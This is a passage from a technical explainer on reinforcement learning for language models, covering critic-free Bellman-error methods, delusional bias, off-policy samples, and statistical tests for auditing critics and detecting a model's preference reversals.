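where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the cosine for the average gradient, which no batch size can improve. For illustration, give PPO $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. PPO's gradient is better below 1,500 responses and GRPO's is better above. In their experiments on mathematics, GRPO led PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ from batches of about 1,000 upwards, but it only drew level with PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.5, where the critic matters less.

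### Training on the Bellman error

Another approach has no separate critic and treats the model's own logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, as values. Training then reduces the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. ShiQ, by Clavier and colleagues, starts from a loss with one squared gap for each token. With a single final reward, training on this loss is slow because each update carries the reward back by only one token. If every prefix had separate values, the reward would take about 1,000 updates to reach the first token of a 1,000-token response. ShiQ therefore uses a version of the loss that spans several steps.

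Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, go further and square one gap for the whole response. Their method, TBRM, needs only one response per prompt and can learn from old data. On AIME 2024, a 7B model trained with TBRM on four responses per prompt scored 30.5%, compared with 28.9% for GRPO. With one response, it scored 24.1%, compared with 25.4% for PPO, but training used a third less memory.

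Values can be inconsistent at some prefixes even when the Bellman error on sampled responses is small. In TBRM, an error of +0.2 at one token and −0.2 at a later one cancel, and they can be detected only from other responses that share the earlier token but not the later one. TBRM's guarantee also assumes that each token fully determines the next prefix, which is false when a tool returns random results. The squared gap then includes the spread between good and bad results, so reducing it can make the values of those results more similar, even though the difference matters for choosing what to do next.

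Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) present another method without a critic in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*. It compares prefixes of the same length across a group of responses. They prove that, given unlimited data and capacity, the method recovers the soft values up to a constant for each prompt and position, which is enough to rank the options at one point in a response.

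### One set of parameters for every prefix

A network uses the same parameters for every prefix, so its behaviour can seldom change at one prefix alone. Suppose a model reaches situation X in 70% of episodes and situation Y in the rest. The prefix shows which situation it is in, but its parameters allow only two behaviours, and it must use the same one in both situations.

| Habit | Success at X | Success at Y | Success from the prompt |
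|---|---|---|---|
| First habit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Second habit | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The second habit is best from the prompt, but the first is best once the model is at X. Unlike in the ticket example, the model has all the information it needs, and only a more flexible network would help. The objective is still consistent, because using the first habit at X and the second at Y scores highest from every point, but the network cannot represent that policy.

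The best policy in a limited class therefore depends on where episodes start. A trainer who begins most new episodes at X, perhaps because it is a hard part of the task, will teach the first habit and lower the success rate from the prompt. VinePPO does not have this effect because it uses its extra completions only to estimate values.

Methods that learn the best reachable value can fail in another way. Q-learning, the best-known of them, computes the value of a prefix by assuming the best next action at every later point, even when the network can make each of those choices separately but not all of them together. In the example, it would combine 0.8 at X with 0.9 at Y and value the route at 0.83, which no policy available to the network can achieve. If another first token led to success 75% of the time, the model would reject it in favor of this route, whose true value is at most 0.69.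 Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier named this problem delusional bias in 2018.

PPO and GRPO avoid this error because they estimate what the current policy achieves, and the network can represent its current policy. The guarantee for TBRM excludes the error by assuming that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the optimal values, although Yuan and colleagues say this can be relaxed to an approximate match. A large language model can distinguish far more situations than a small network, so severe conflicts should be rarer. They can't disappear entirely, because a model that learned every prefix separately would never generalize.

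### Samples from another policy

Large training runs often learn from responses that a slightly older model wrote, or that the generating software produced with slightly different probabilities. The advantages then reflect what happens when the older policy continues. In the three-token tree, for example, samples from the coin-toss policy would still favour *a* as the first token even after the model had changed enough to make *b* better. Fresh samples correct this estimation error.

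PPO's probability ratio corrects only for the change in the current token's probability. Wei and colleagues also drop a token from the update if its probability under the new policy is less than half, or more than five times, its probability under the policy that generated it. This limits extreme updates, but the advantages of the remaining tokens are still computed from the old policy's continuations.

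### First test: restart from successive prefixes

An auditor can check a critic in the way Kazemnejad and colleagues did. Take a set of responses, cut each one at several points, let the model finish many times from each cut, and compare the success rates with the critic's values. With $K$ completions and a true success rate $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

The standard error is largest when $p$ is 0.5. With 256 completions it is then 0.031, so even a perfect critic would differ from the measured rate by more than 0.05 about 11% of the time. Sampling noise therefore explains some of the misses in VinePPO's comparison, but far from all. About 400 completions per prefix give a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, and 400 at each of two prefixes are enough to detect a change of 0.10 about 80% of the time. Prefixes cut from the same response are correlated, so an auditor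 learns more from 100 problems with five prefixes each than from five problems with 100 prefixes each. At 400 completions per prefix, either design needs 200,000 completions.

The restart has to reproduce everything that affects the outcome, including the remaining token budget, the state of any tools and the sampling settings. An auditor can check this by sampling many next tokens from the policy at one prefix, measuring the success rate after each, and averaging the rates. The average should match the success rate at the prefix itself, apart from noise, because true success rates are Bellman-consistent by definition. If it does not, the fault is in the restart and not in the model. An auditor who selects the largest jumps for closer study should remeasure them with new completions, since some will have been large by chance.

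### Second test: compare the plan with the later choice

Success rates cannot reveal a preference reversal, because they measure how well the policy performs, not which route it had planned to take. The critic studies by Kazemnejad and colleagues and by Li and colleagues therefore do not show how often trained models reverse their choices. A test for reversals has to give the model the same choice at two different times, with the same information each time.

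For example, a tester could give the model a draft program and two options for finishing the task, which are to submit the draft or to run a long check first. The model must do several thousand tokens of unrelated work before either option. In one version, it announces its choice before the unrelated work, and in the other, it chooses when it reaches the options. The later version should not contain the earlier announcement, or the test will measure whether the model sticks to its announced choice. A long context can affect the choice by itself, so the early version should have unrelated text of the same length before the question.

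Disagreement between the two choices is weak evidence of a reversal, because a model that picks at random both times will disagree with itself in about half the tasks. Better evidence is many more changes in one direction than in the other. Suppose the choices differ in 120 of 400 tasks. If 80 of these go from checking to submitting and 40 go the other way, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.0003$). At that rate of disagreement, a test on 400 tasks would detect a net shift of about eight percentage points 80% of the time.

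The direction of the shift helps identify its cause. Hyperbolic weights or GiGPO's mixed discounts should move choices from the long route to the short one as the branch approaches. A constant horizon can move them the other way. The model's announcement may not reliably predict what it would have done, so a stronger version of the test lets the model make a binding choice at the start, for instance by calling a tool that schedules the check.

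The training objective still may not have caused a shift, because the model may have learned from human text to make plans without learning to follow them. To test the objective, the developer has to train matched models that differ only in the suspected component, such as GiGPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ and with $\gamma = 1$, and compare their shifts. Detecting an eight-point difference between two models takes about 800 tasks per model. The developer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since one unusual run could produce the difference.
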